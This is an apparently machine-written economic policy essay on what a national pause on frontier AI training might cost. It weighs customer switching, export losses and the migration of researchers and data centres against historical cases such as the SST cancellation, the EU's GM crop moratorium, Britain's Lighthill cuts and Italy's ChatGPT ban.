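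Gaining a large share of an industry does not guarantee much profit from it. China gained a large share of world shipbuilding with heavy government support, but Barwick and Kalouptsidi (2025) found that the policy earned low returns, left yards idle and lowered ship prices worldwide. Part of the benefit of China's subsidies therefore went to foreign ship buyers.

Cotton and shipbuilding may also make lasting effects look more common than they are, because researchers have good reason to choose industries where something dramatic happened. *The Dynamics of Comparative Advantage* instead uses a statistical model of how countries' export strengths rise and fall. In its simulations, most effects of trade policies aimed at particular industries disappear within 10 to 20 years. That is much less time than the effect on French cotton lasted, but far longer than any pause Amodei or Lifland has proposed.

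### Would AI customers come back?

Models are probably the easiest part of AI to replace. A company can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, although it then has to test its product again. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes businesses that already use frontier models for complex work and cheap open-weight ones for routine tasks. These customers could leave a paused country's developers quickly and return just as quickly once its models were better again.

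Customers might hesitate to return after a pause if they feared another interruption. When export controls took Anthropic's Fable off the market, companies and foreign governments reacted angrily, according to Rhodium Group. More of them came to see closed models as a risk, because someone else could cut off their access. Nobody can revoke an open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded. A pause that kept existing models on sale would give customers much less reason to leave than one that withdrew them.

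Chinese developers also compete on price, so America could lose much more export revenue than China gains. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, but Luong gives their prices as $4.81 and $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). If a foreign company moved $4.81 million of work from the American model to the Chinese one, American exports would fall by $4.81 million, Chinese exports would rise by $1.20 million, and the company would save the other $3.61 million. If the company ran Kimi's open weights on its own computers, Moonshot might earn nothing.

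Open-weight models could still give China a lasting advantage through the software that other people build around them. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Luong reports that Qwen had the largest family of modified versions on the site and was also the most downloaded. She describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Customers who have bought chips and trained staff to run open-weight models also have less reason to return to a closed American model.

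This resembles learning by doing, but with unusually large spillovers. American developers can study a published model too, and frontier laboratories everywhere now use techniques that DeepSeek helped to popularise. In Krugman's terms, openness raises δ and makes it less likely that a temporary stop permanently moves the industry. But Chinese companies can keep private the data they collect from using AI in their factories. Luong thinks these data could become an advantage that American developers cannot easily copy, even if their models score higher on tests.

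Cloud customers switch providers less readily than model customers. They have stored data with a provider and written software for its systems, and many have signed multi-year contracts. A limit on training would leave the providers' data centres running. American cloud companies also host some Chinese open-weight models, so a foreign customer could switch to a Chinese model while still paying an American company for computing. But if a ban forced cloud customers to leave, the same obstacles to switching would discourage them from coming back.

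Experience matters a great deal in chipmaking, but much of it builds up in the Taiwanese factories that make American designs. If a pause reduced orders, those factories would learn more slowly and Chinese factories would narrow the gap somewhat, but the Chinese factories would still need foreign technology. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and they think limited access to it helps explain why China has struggled to reach the frontier. A short pause on AI research would not give China that access. Chip export limits are a separate policy with their own costs to sellers.

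### How large are the exports at risk?

No official figure exists for the world's trade in AI services, because the standard international classification of services has no separate heading for AI. A foreign subscription to a chatbot, an American company's sale of computing power and a licence for software with AI built into it can fall under different headings, such as computer services or charges for intellectual property, along with sales that have nothing to do with AI. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) writes that AI makes up a large share of America's surplus in digital trade, but gives no number. The White House analysis she cites covers digitally enabled services in general, including finance and consulting delivered online.

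The spread of Chinese open-weight models is also hard to measure. Counts of downloads and modified versions show what interests developers, but one person can upload dozens of versions that nobody uses, and a company can download a model once and run it for thousands of employees. Users don't have to report to the developer, so nobody has a complete count of them. It is even harder to tell how many would otherwise have paid for an American model. There are also no data on how many customers return after a pause.

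A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose American companies sold $100 billion of AI services abroad each year, a pause cost them a tenth of those sales, and half of the lost customers did not return afterward. The continuing loss would start at $5 billion a year. If it faded steadily over 15 years, the middle of the range in *The Dynamics of Comparative Advantage*, lost sales would total $37.5 billion. If the workers and capital behind those sales could earn 70% as much elsewhere, the loss of income would be about $11 billion, not counting any effect on the prices of other American exports.

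This is small compared with the lost productivity in the earlier example, where a one-year pause cost 0.5% of GDP, or about $170 billion a year until the country caught up. But if AI exports grew to $1 trillion a year before the pause, the loss under the same assumptions would be about $110 billion. A country that expects AI to become one of its main exports could therefore lose more from a long pause than its current sales suggest.

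## Would researchers, companies and data centres move abroad?

A country that kept its researchers and companies during a pause could restart quickly afterwards, but if they left, it might have to do without them for years. Governments have restricted stem-cell research, visas for skilled workers and Bitcoin mining, and researchers have measured the effects on scientists, companies and machines.

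### When is moving worthwhile?

Moving takes time and money, so it is worthwhile only if the pause lasts long enough. Suppose an AI company values a month of unrestricted research at $50 million, and moving its research team abroad would cost $300 million and take four months. It would need six months of research abroad to cover the cost, so it would move only if it expected the pause to last more than ten months. If the rules at home still allowed research worth $25 million a month, the company would gain only half as much by moving, and the pause would have to last more than 16 months. A company that doubted the official end date might leave even if the pause turned out to be short.

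Researchers also consider pay, family, colleagues and how much compute they would have in the new job. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so most researchers who left would have less. But some foreign researchers might have to leave, because the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled foreigners, ties the holder to an employer. If they lost their jobs because of a pause, they would need a new sponsor to stay.

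Many researchers might instead move to other work at home, such as safety research or building products with existing models. This would harm the country much less than if they moved abroad. Suppose it has 100 frontier researchers and its rival has 80. If five change jobs at home, its lead shrinks from 20 researchers to 15, and the five can return when the pause ends. If they join the rival, its lead shrinks to 10, and they may never come back.

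### What did American stem-cell scientists do?

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them usually destroys a human embryo. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The limits lasted until March 2009. Scientists could still use private or state money, but the federal government funded most academic biomedical research. According to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California was limiting his embryonic stem cell work because using private funding meant raising the money and setting up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment.

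Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, surveyed 365 American stem-cell scientists in autumn 2005 and, a few months later, 1,029 biomedical researchers in less controversial fields. Among laboratory heads, 34% of the stem-cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the others. Stem-cell scientists in states that restricted the research rated their chance of leaving about one point higher on a ten-point scale, after adjusting for age, tenure and other differences.

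An earlier article by Levine, quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), looked at job offers over the previous year. Heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as those in other fields to have received at least one offer, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. But 34% of the offers to stem-cell scientists came from California, where voters had approved $3 billion for the research in 2004. The figures show how many scientists could have left the country or were thinking of changing jobs, but not how many emigrated. Only about a third of the scientists Levine contacted replied, and those thinking of moving may have been more willing to answer.

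*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect on research itself by separately counting the American and foreign papers that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells. It did the same for papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Scientists in the United States had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the funding limits applied only to stem cells. The comparison shows how far American stem-cell research fell behind foreign research, after allowing for the general spread of science to other countries.

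American output was 51% lower than expected in 2001, 59% lower in 2002–03 and 29% lower in 2004–07. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically clear. The August announcement can't explain much of the fall in 2001, because papers usually appear six months to a year after a project starts. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty about the policy after the 2000 presidential election may have discouraged scientists. A country that debated an AI pause for a year could likewise lose some research before the pause began.

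The recovery was nearly complete among researchers at the 25 leading American universities but only partial among those at other institutions. The leading universities could raise money from other sources. Harvard's stem-cell institute, founded in 2004, had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell sharply in 2001 but not in later years, which suggests that some scientists took advantage of other countries' looser rules without moving there.

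Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall loss. From 1999 to 2010, Americans contributed to 34% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. There could still have been a large early fall, which would hardly affect the total because scientists published only 42 stem-cell papers in the field's first five years. State governments made up for some of the missing federal money, providing $250 million in 2007 alone. Research grew quickly in the states that paid for it early and declined in those that never did.

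Countries with stricter rules did worse in embryonic stem cell research. Vakili and colleagues identified ten, including Germany, France and Japan, that constrained it, typically by banning it. Together they produced 11% of the papers in that field, but 25% of those on RNA interference and 28% of those on other stem cells. Cultural attitudes may explain some of the difference, since scientists there might have avoided the subject even without a law. These countries' strong output in the other fields suggests that many of their scientists stayed and worked on something else.

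American scientists recovered because the restricted work remained legal and other funders paid for it. A law against training frontier models would also bind companies, donors and state governments, so the ten stricter countries are a better guide to how much frontier research a country would lose. Pacing, as Amodei describes it, would leave most work legal, so a country should lose much less research.

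### Where did companies move skilled jobs?

A company can move jobs abroad even if its existing staff stay where they are. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2019) compares American multinationals that had relied heavily on H-1B visas with those that had not applied for any, before and after the annual limit on new visas fell in 2004. Employment at both groups' foreign offices had been fairly flat before 2004. Afterwards, it grew by 27% more at the companies that had relied on the visas.

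Heavy users of the visas may have had other reasons to expand abroad, so Glennon also used the lotteries that the government held when applications exceeded the limit. Companies that by chance got fewer visas than they wanted also hired more people abroad. In a later version of the paper, Glennon (2020) estimated that multinationals hired an average of about 40 people abroad for every 100 rejected visas, and that the most international ones hired about 90.

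Most of the jobs went to China, India and Canada. China and India had many of the workers the companies wanted. Canada had fewer, but it was close to American headquarters and admitted skilled foreign workers more easily. Microsoft opened an office in Vancouver, for example. The effect was visible in 2005, the first full year after the change, and grew as the limit became more restrictive. Companies that relied heavily on the visas were also 6% more likely to start research in a country where they had done none before.

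The visa limit stopped companies from hiring certain people in the United States, but it did not stop any research there. A pause would stop research without stopping hiring, so a company would still have researchers at home but they could not do their old jobs. It would have to persuade them to move or hire new people elsewhere. However, frontier developers resemble the companies that responded most to the visa limit, because they employ many foreign researchers and some already have large offices abroad. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London.

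A government could make a pause harder to avoid by applying it to its companies wherever they train models. Google then couldn't avoid an American pause by training in London, but its researchers could still resign and join a foreign company. Start-ups would have fewer options, because many have no foreign office to expand. Glennon told a Senate committee that start-ups are more likely to fail when they cannot hire immigrants, so some of the loss from a pause might come from small companies closing.

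### How fast did Bitcoin machines leave China?

Bitcoin miners use specialised computers to compete to process transactions in the digital currency, and the winners earn new coins. The Chinese government banned mining in June 2021, but Rauchs (2021) reported in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share of the world's mining power had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. The ban therefore sped up a decline that was under way. The figures come from a research centre at Cambridge University that collects location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners that share their earnings.

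According to The Cryptonomist, China's share was 34% in June and zero in July. Rauchs's follow-up, *Geographic shift* (2021), found that the world's total mining power fell by 38% in June, about as much as China had contributed, which suggests Chinese miners switched off their machines at nearly the same time. In July and August the total rose by 20% as some of the machines started up abroad. By the end of December it had almost regained its old level, and in February 2022 it reached a record, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

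These are the Cambridge estimates of each country's share of mining power:

| | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| **United States** | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| **Kazakhstan** | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| **Russia** | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The United States gained most. In the year to January 2022, its mining power rose to about four and a half times its earlier level. The increase was larger than China's loss, and part of it came from new machines. Kazakhstan also gained quickly but then had repeated power cuts. Its government then raised taxes on miners and began to crack down on unregistered ones.

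China recovered to a fifth of the world's Bitcoin mining while the ban was in force. Its estimated share jumped from zero in August to 22% in September, too fast for miners to have built that many hidden sites. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many had never stopped, and had used foreign internet connections to hide their location. So some of the machines that seemed to leave China in the summer of 2021 probably stayed. Even so, going by the Cambridge figures, China had only about half as much mining power in January 2022 as a year earlier. Its share was 14% in late 2025, the third largest in the world, according to Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025).

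### Why are AI data centres harder to move?

AI data centres would be harder to move abroad than Bitcoin mines. Bitcoin machines work separately, so a miner can ship them and restart them wherever there is cheap electricity and an internet connection. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips with fast links between them, in a building with powerful cooling. A company could ship the chips in a few weeks, but a suitable building takes years to plan, build and connect to the grid. Meanwhile the chips would earn nothing and lose value as newer ones came out.

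Few countries have enough spare electricity and floor space to host the data centres that would move. If the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, the ratio Parrack gives, then moving a tenth of it would require almost as much data-centre capacity as China uses for all its AI. Kazakhstan struggled to power cryptocurrency mining, a much less demanding industry.

Export licences are another obstacle, because American companies need government permission to send advanced AI chips to many countries. The rules also cover chips that Taiwanese factories make to American designs. If the United States paused, it could refuse licences to companies trying to avoid the pause. A smaller country would have less control over where its companies' chips went, although American rules would still limit where they could go.

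Companies would also have less reason to move than the Bitcoin miners did. China banned mining, the only use for mining machines, whereas companies could keep using their AI chips to serve customers at home unless the pause also banned the use of AI.

The greater risk is that companies would build their next data centres abroad. Americans spend $840 billion on data centres each year. If a pause drove a tenth of that spending abroad, $84 billion worth of new capacity would be built in other countries, and it would remain there after the pause. Companies can also rent compute abroad and use it over the internet, as Chinese laboratories do, so researchers could train a model in another country without leaving home unless the law forbade that too.

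Some developers might break the rules, as the Chinese miners did. A frontier training run would be hard to hide, because it uses as much electricity as a town and many people know about it. Small experiments, where many improvements to models begin, would be much easier to hide.

### Where do AI researchers work now?

The United States has far more AI researchers than other countries, but it is attracting fewer new ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year. These figures imply that arrivals were at 55% of their 2017 level a year earlier, then dropped to 11%. More researchers still enter the country than leave it, according to Fortune (2026).

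Stanford counted 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,500 in Germany (ETV Bharat, 2026). The count probably misses many people in China, since it ranks India second. In 2025 more of these specialists left India, Canada and Germany than arrived. Europe still has strong centres, and Switzerland has the most AI researchers and developers per person of any country (The Next Web, 2026).

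The share of the very best AI researchers who work in the United States fell from almost three-fifths in 2019 to two-fifths in 2022, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). A Paulson Institute study cited by KrASIA found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. If a pause made these researchers leave, China would be an obvious destination for many of them.

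Few top Chinese AI researchers have left the United States so far. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes American strength in AI as enduring and "built on Chinese talent". Sheehan followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, KrASIA reports. The 87 stayed through years of tension between the two countries, but they could work on frontier models throughout.

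### Would a short pause drive people out?

All three restrictions were long or open-ended: the stem-cell limits lasted more than seven years, the visa limit had no end date, and China still bans Bitcoin mining. If a government paused frontier training for six months and companies believed the pause would end on time, few would find it worth moving, and they could give their researchers other work in the meantime. A pause of several years, or one the government kept extending, would be more like the earlier cases.

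The figures for Chinese researchers give a rough idea of how many people might leave. Of the 100 Sheehan followed, 13 left in six years, or about 2.2 a year. If a one-year pause multiplied departures by 1.6, the ratio Levine found for job offers of all kinds, one or two more would leave. If it multiplied them by 5.3, the ratio for foreign offers, about nine more would leave. Nine is probably too high for a one-year pause, because many people turn down job offers and the stem-cell limits had been in force for four years when Levine did the survey. But even a few departures could matter if they included people who knew how to train the best models.

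Young researchers are more likely to move whatever the policy. In Levine's surveys, 73% of graduate students and recent PhDs in stem-cell research expected to leave their institution within three to four years, as did 79% of those in other fields. A pause could therefore affect where they went more than whether they moved. Among those who said where they would prefer to go, 21% of the young stem-cell scientists chose another country, compared with 7% of the others. Levine thinks this was probably because more of the stem-cell scientists came from abroad, as many young AI researchers in the United States did.

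## What happened when one country held back a technology?

Stem-cell limits and the Bitcoin ban show who moves when a government restricts an activity, but they show little about what happens to an industry's sales over the following decades. Five other cases give some idea. The United States cancelled a supersonic airliner, the European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops, Britain cut its AI research in the 1970s, Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks, and China reined in its internet companies. People predicted serious damage in several of these cases, so their warnings can be checked against what happened.

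### Did America lose the airliner market by cancelling its supersonic jet?

In March 1971 the US Congress stopped funding the supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that Boeing was designing to carry up to 298 passengers at nearly 1,800 miles an hour. Britain and France continued developing Concorde, and the Soviet Union continued developing the Tu-144. Prototypes of both were already flying.

Fear of foreign competition had helped start the American programme. In November 1962 Najeeb Halaby, the head of American civil aviation, warned President Kennedy that a successful Concorde would make the United States "relinquish world civil transport leadership" and lose more than 50,000 jobs, according to *Role of Concorde*.

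By 1971 the forecasts were more detailed. Magruder (1971), the programme's director, told a House subcommittee that without an SST the United States would import 200 Concordes for $7.0 billion and lose $10.1 billion of exports between 1978 and 1990. The total of $17.1 billion would rise to almost $30 billion if airlines also bought their other aircraft from Europe and demanded more of the manufacturing work in return for orders. The Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' lobby group, estimated a trade loss of $22 billion and said 150,000 jobs were at stake.

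Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, seven with British Airways and seven with Air France. American airlines bought none, so the $7.0 billion of imports never happened. The Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year.

The forecast of lost exports is harder to check, because nobody knows how many SSTs Boeing would have sold. The Aerospace Industries Association expected foreign airlines to buy 270, which at the estimated price of $37 million each comes to roughly the $10.1 billion forecast. Airlines soon showed little interest in supersonic aircraft. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973, months before oil prices began to quadruple. Magruder had told Congress that every airline cost was rising except fuel. The American SST would have been larger than Concorde and cheaper to run per seat, but it still would have burned a lot of fuel and flown at full speed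 only over the sea.

Officials' trade estimates had been closer to the truth in 1969. Magruder explained that those estimates relied on cables from American embassies, which suggested that Concorde would probably never reach commercially viable production. Most agencies changed their minds in 1970 because the test flights were going well. But the flights only showed that Concorde could do what its engineers had promised, which was a poor guide to whether airlines could make money from it.

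The cancellation eliminated jobs. About 17,000 people were working on the prototypes, and Magruder thought the programme supported at least 50,000 jobs in all. But by the Aerospace Industries Association's count, the industry had lost nearly 400,000 workers in the two years before the vote, and the 17,000 jobs equalled about 4% of those losses. The National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* attributes the slump to cuts in space and military spending and a downturn in civil aviation, with the SST as one of the three commercial programmes that mattered most.

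One warning did come true, though much later. In *The SST and the Good Earth* (1970), Magruder said that European manufacturers could soon offer airlines Concorde for prestigious routes, a 250-seat "airbus" for busy ones, and a smaller French jet, the Mercure. Together these might break America's hold on the airliner market, where it had about 84% of sales. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, and in 2024 it delivered 766 to Boeing's 348.

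Airbus caught up with Boeing by selling ordinary subsonic jets, beginning with a 250-seat model. This took more than 30 years, during which European governments lent Airbus money to develop new models and Boeing made serious mistakes. Airlines bought only ten of another European subsonic jet, the Mercure. An American supersonic airliner would not obviously have prevented Airbus's rise, and it might have made things worse for Boeing by tying up its engineers while Airbus was improving the aircraft that most airlines wanted.

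### What did Europe lose by refusing genetically modified crops?

The European Union approved a genetically modified (GM) crop for planting in October 1998, then approved no new GM products until May 2004. Research remained legal, but companies had little reason to develop crops they might never be allowed to sell.

The decline in field trials is the best-documented loss, because companies and institutes had to notify the authorities of each trial. According to Nature Biotechnology's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, European notifications fell from 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001 and an estimated 33 in 2002, while the United States had between 900 and 1,100 a year. Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, blamed the 76% fall between 1998 and 2001 mainly on the moratorium.

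Companies also dropped research. A survey for the European Commission found that 61% of private companies had cancelled GM projects, the NZ Herald reported. Klaus Menrad, who wrote the survey report, warned that the longer the moratorium lasted, the more likely companies were to move their research out of the EU. The Commission's research centre later found that small companies had given up innovative plant research and large ones had moved laboratories, field trials and product launches elsewhere, according to Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology*.

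The moratorium was one of several reasons GM field trials declined in the EU. Public support for GM crops and food fell in every EU country except Spain and Austria between 1996 and 1999, according to European Sources Online's *Public hostility scaring biotech companies away, warns Busquin*. Companies that expected shoppers to refuse GM food would have cut their trials even without the moratorium. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reported that only about 22% of respondents to the Commission's survey gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling projects. Activists also destroyed trial plots, and Environment Daily's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004) listed fear of such attacks as one reason trials kept declining in most member states after new rules took effect in 2001.

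Lifting the moratorium did not bring the industry back. European farmers still plant almost no GM crops apart from one type of maize, mostly in Spain and Portugal. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant-science business to North Carolina, complaining that too many European consumers, farmers and politicians rejected the technology. The moratorium formally lasted less than six years, but its effect was close to permanent because the opposition behind it persisted. A country planning a temporary AI pause could face the same problem if voters came to see the pause as normal.

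GM crops made money elsewhere, and by 2019 farmers were growing them on about 190 million hectares, mostly in North and South America. In 2018 Bayer, another German company, bought the American GM pioneer Monsanto. The campaign group ETC estimated that Bayer had 23% of world seed sales in 2020, ahead of the American company Corteva with 17%. The purchase put Europe back in first place by ownership, but much of the research that Bayer acquired was in St. Louis. Investors in a country that paused AI could likewise buy shares in foreign developers and receive part of the profits, but this would not bring the researchers or their knowledge into the country.

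European livestock farmers lost less than the seed industry. They kept importing tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, most of it genetically modified, so they still got cheap feed from crops that neighbouring farmers could not plant. Some of the cost fell on foreign exporters. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 that Europe was shutting out their crops, and a panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals.

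### Did Britain recover from cutting AI research?

Britain cut research in AI itself when it had one of the strongest groups in the world. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) counts Edinburgh among the few centres then working on AI, with Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Its researchers built Freddy, a robot that could recognise the parts of a wooden toy in a heap and assemble them.

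The Science Research Council, which paid for much of this work, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. His 1973 report supported research on automation and on modelling the brain but strongly criticised the work on robots and language. Lighthill even questioned whether AI made sense as a single field, as the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, replied that Britain should spend more, particularly on better computers.

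In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019) recalls a drastic cut in funding. He had joined the University of Edinburgh as a researcher in 1971, and by 1979 its AI department had only four academic staff.

Most of the best-known departures were to other posts in Britain, though. Christopher Longuet-Higgins moved to the University of Sussex. Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin joined Edinburgh's computer science department, and Michie ran a separate unit at the university before helping to found an institute in Glasgow. The biggest loss may have been Geoffrey Hinton, who was still a student when the report came out. Hinton, whose doctoral thesis Longuet-Higgins supervised, left for the United States in 1978 after struggling to find support in Britain. He did much of his early work on neural networks there and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for it.

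Lighthill may get too much of the blame. The department's founders had been quarrelling for years, and one of them, Richard Gregory, left for Bristol in 1970. *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) says the research council commissioned the review because it had heard about the discord. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) found that the council also steered Lighthill's supposedly independent report at the start. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that the resulting changes had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", but he was defending his own record. Confidence in AI also fell in the United States, though by less, so Britain's relative loss was smaller than its absolute loss.

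The researchers who stayed did important work despite the funding cuts. David Warren developed Edinburgh's version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, which strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. That project alarmed the British government, which then started funding AI research again.

The Alvey Programme, which began in 1983, put £350 million into computing research shared between companies and universities. The AI department at Edinburgh grew from four academic staff to 15. Georghiou, who helped to evaluate the programme, judged in *To every thing there is a season* (2018) that it had largely met its technical goals and built a large community of researchers.

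The Alvey programme's commercial results were much weaker. Leading participants such as GEC and Plessey were losing ground to foreign competitors, and few firms were able or willing to use the programme's research. One project had to use British hardware that was, by one account, far worse than the American alternative. One exception was a project at the electronics company Racal, which contributed to the mobile phone service that Racal launched as Vodafone in 1985.

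Britain rebuilt its university research within a few years after funding returned, but it did not gain an AI industry. The cuts of 1973 were probably not the reason. British electronics firms were struggling in areas that Lighthill never reviewed, and there were few AI products to sell in the 1970s. Lighthill predicted that real benefits were at least 25 years away, which was too pessimistic for some uses but not absurd. A country that stopped frontier research today would give up a technology with a very large market, and to resume, it would have to rebuild teams in companies as well as universities.

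### What did Italy's month without ChatGPT cost?

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ruled that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. It restored the service four weeks later after adding privacy notices and an age check. The case is unusually useful to economists because the order came without warning, so firms could not prepare for it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries, using records from GitHub, where many programmers store their code. Italian output fell by around 50%, relative to output elsewhere, in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. The loss equals one day's work, or about 5% of a programmer's output over four weeks and 0.4% over a year.

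Programmers quickly got round the ban. Google searches and data from Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed that the use of tools for avoiding internet blocks rose significantly. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the effort of adapting was disruptive, so some output was probably lost because people spent time finding a way back to ChatGPT.

The recovery does not show that programmers could manage without AI. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the two economists point out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. A ban on all AI tools would have left fewer substitutes. Programmers also depend on AI far more now than they did four months after ChatGPT's release.

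Investors seem to have expected much greater damage. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms. Smaller firms suffered more. *A cautionary tale* (2023), an account of the study by Olin Business School, part of the university where one of the researchers works, suggested that the ban might have produced the strongest evidence so far of how much the technology mattered to business.

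A month of lower productivity can't explain a fall of 9%. If a company's shares are worth 20 years of its profits, losing a month's profit would reduce their value by only about 0.4%. Investors may have feared that the ban would last, or that Italy would restrict other AI products. They may also have had less information. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, the same researchers found that Italian financial analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Some of the 9% could also reflect unrelated news about the industries most exposed to AI.

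The share prices suggest that uncertainty about how long a restriction will last and how far it will spread could cost more than the restriction itself. But Italy banned the use of one foreign product and had no frontier developer to hold back, so its ban doesn't show what effects a limit on training would have.

### Did China's crackdown hold back its AI companies?

China began its crackdown in November 2020, when regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling more than $30 billion of shares two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores, and banned tutoring companies from making a profit on school subjects. Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. In March 2022 analysts at JPMorgan called the country's internet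 companies "uninvestable" for the next six to 12 months.

Investment in new companies fell sharply. The Chinese data firm IT Juzi counted 51,302 start-ups founded in 2018 and only 1,202 in 2023. The real fall was probably smaller, because data firms often don't learn of a company until it raises money, which may be years after its founding. The decline had also begun before the crackdown, and Covid lockdowns, a property slump and American restrictions all discouraged investors. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in Chinese AI at $7.8 billion in 2023, down 44% in a year. In the United States it rose by 22% to $67.2 billion.

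China's new rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. To offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company had to register its algorithm and pass a security assessment that included checks on political content. The rules did not cover research or tools that a company used only internally. The search company Baidu presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, more than five months later. Regulators then sped up, and by the end of 2024 they had registered 302 services.

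China's approval system delayed products without stopping companies from training better models. It also gave Chinese developers some protection, because ChatGPT was not available in China and no foreign company could win over the waiting customers. An American company delayed at home would not have that protection abroad.

Two of China's most successful AI developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, were founded in 2023, when the outlook for investment was at its worst. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, so it did not need venture capital. Moonshot raised money from Alibaba, one of the crackdown's main targets. Within three years Moonshot had the world's strongest open-weight model, only months behind the best American models.

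JPMorgan's analysts judged investors' mood correctly but poorly predicted what Chinese companies would be able to build. It is unclear whether China would be further ahead without the crackdown. Companies that had lost a large part of their market value had less to spend on chips and researchers just as language models became important. But the government wanted money and engineers to move from consumer apps to more advanced technology, and some may have. American chip controls, which began in October 2022, affected the same companies at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate from those of Beijing's policies.

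### Which differences mattered most?

| | How long it lasted | Did the technology prove profitable? | Could people get foreign versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American SST** | Permanently | No | Yes, but American airlines did not want them |
| **GM crops in the EU** | Less than six years officially, much longer in practice | Yes | As animal feed, but seldom as seed |
| **British AI research** | About ten years | Not much at the time | Yes |
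| **ChatGPT in Italy** | Four weeks | Too early to tell in 2023 | Only by getting round the block, though similar tools remained |
| **Chinese internet and AI companies** | About three years for the crackdown, while chatbot approval continues | Yes | Mostly not |

Profitability seems to have mattered most. The American government gave up the SST for good and lost little because there was hardly any market for it. Europe held back a technology that farmers elsewhere wanted, and its seed companies moved research abroad and mostly did not bring it back. How long the restriction lasted also mattered. Italian programmers recovered within days, whereas European plant scientists had years to conclude that their prospects were better elsewhere.

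Access to foreign versions of a technology helped users but did not help domestic producers. European farmers could feed their animals American soya, and British companies could buy American computers, but the American sellers got the profits and the experience. In China, by contrast, users had to wait for domestic chatbots, while the companies that made them had the market to themselves.

Five cases are too few to separate these effects. The only long restriction on a clearly profitable technology was Europe's on GM crops, which also faced the strongest public opposition, so it is unclear how much of Europe's loss came from the law rather than from that opposition. The Chinese case shows that an industry can grow despite heavy government interference, but Beijing wanted its companies to succeed even as it tried to control them.

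### Are the remembered cases typical?

People remember restraint on a technology that later succeeds as a blunder, and usually forget restraint on one that fails, so the historical record can make restraint look like a mistake far more often than it was. Suppose governments held back 100 technologies, of which 20 would have succeeded. If historians and journalists wrote about 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, readers would know of 16 of each. Restraint would seem to have been a mistake half the time, when it was a mistake only a fifth of the time.

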